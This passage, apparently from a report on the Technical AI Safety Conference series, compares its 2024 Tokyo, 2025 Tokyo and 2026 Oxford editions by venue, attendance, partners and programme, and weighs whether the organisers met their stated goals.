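|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Plaza Heisei, Tokyo | Two days | 150 | 18 talks and a poster session |
| 2025 | Tokyo Midtown Tower | One afternoon | 120 | One talk and two workshops |
| 2026 | Examination Schools, Oxford | One day | 300 | Eight talks, two panels and a poster session |

The second conference took place on 12 April 2025 and was much shorter, with a five-hour programme and an evening social for 80 people. The organisers' event page, *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025*, lists workshops by Ryota Kanai of Araya on consciousness in AI and links between brains, and by Adam Gleave of the safety research organisation FAR.AI on securing advanced AI. Workshops and a social suit what the 2024 respondents had asked for. They are also cheaper than 18 talks, and the organisers had been looking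 for sponsors since the previous summer.

Before the event, the Technical AI Safety Conference page listed 203 people as "going", with no places left and a waiting list open. Afterwards it showed "169 Went". The room had 120 seats, so this is probably a count of registrations rather than attendees. Attendance may have been a little above or below the 2024 figure.

Rogers had moved back to Britain by then, and the third conference was held there, in Oxford, on 14 May 2026. Noeon's partner was the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group. The conference page did not list AI Safety Tokyo as a partner, and none of the eight speakers came from a Japanese institution. The subject had also widened, with talks on AI regulation and on cooperation between the West and China, and a panel on governance.

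The move to Oxford is some evidence that the organisers met their third goal, at least for Noeon, because an established university group was willing to organise a conference with it. Kidd's programme, MATS, sponsored the event.

The evidence on the fourth goal is mixed. Changing city is not an obstacle in itself, since large academic conferences move every year and researchers still attend. The capacity of 300 also suggests that the organisers expected more people than had come to Tokyo. For comparison, FAR.AI's *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* drew 129 participants. It took place three months after TAIS 2024 and just before a major machine-learning conference that many of them could attend on the same trip.

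A Schelling conference needs people who keep coming back. None of the nine speakers the organisers named in 2024 was among the eight in Oxford, but Fazl Barez, who shared the poster prize in Tokyo, returned to give the opening talk. The organisers said they hoped to welcome back everyone from the first two years, but they have not published how many people attended in Oxford or how many of them had been before.
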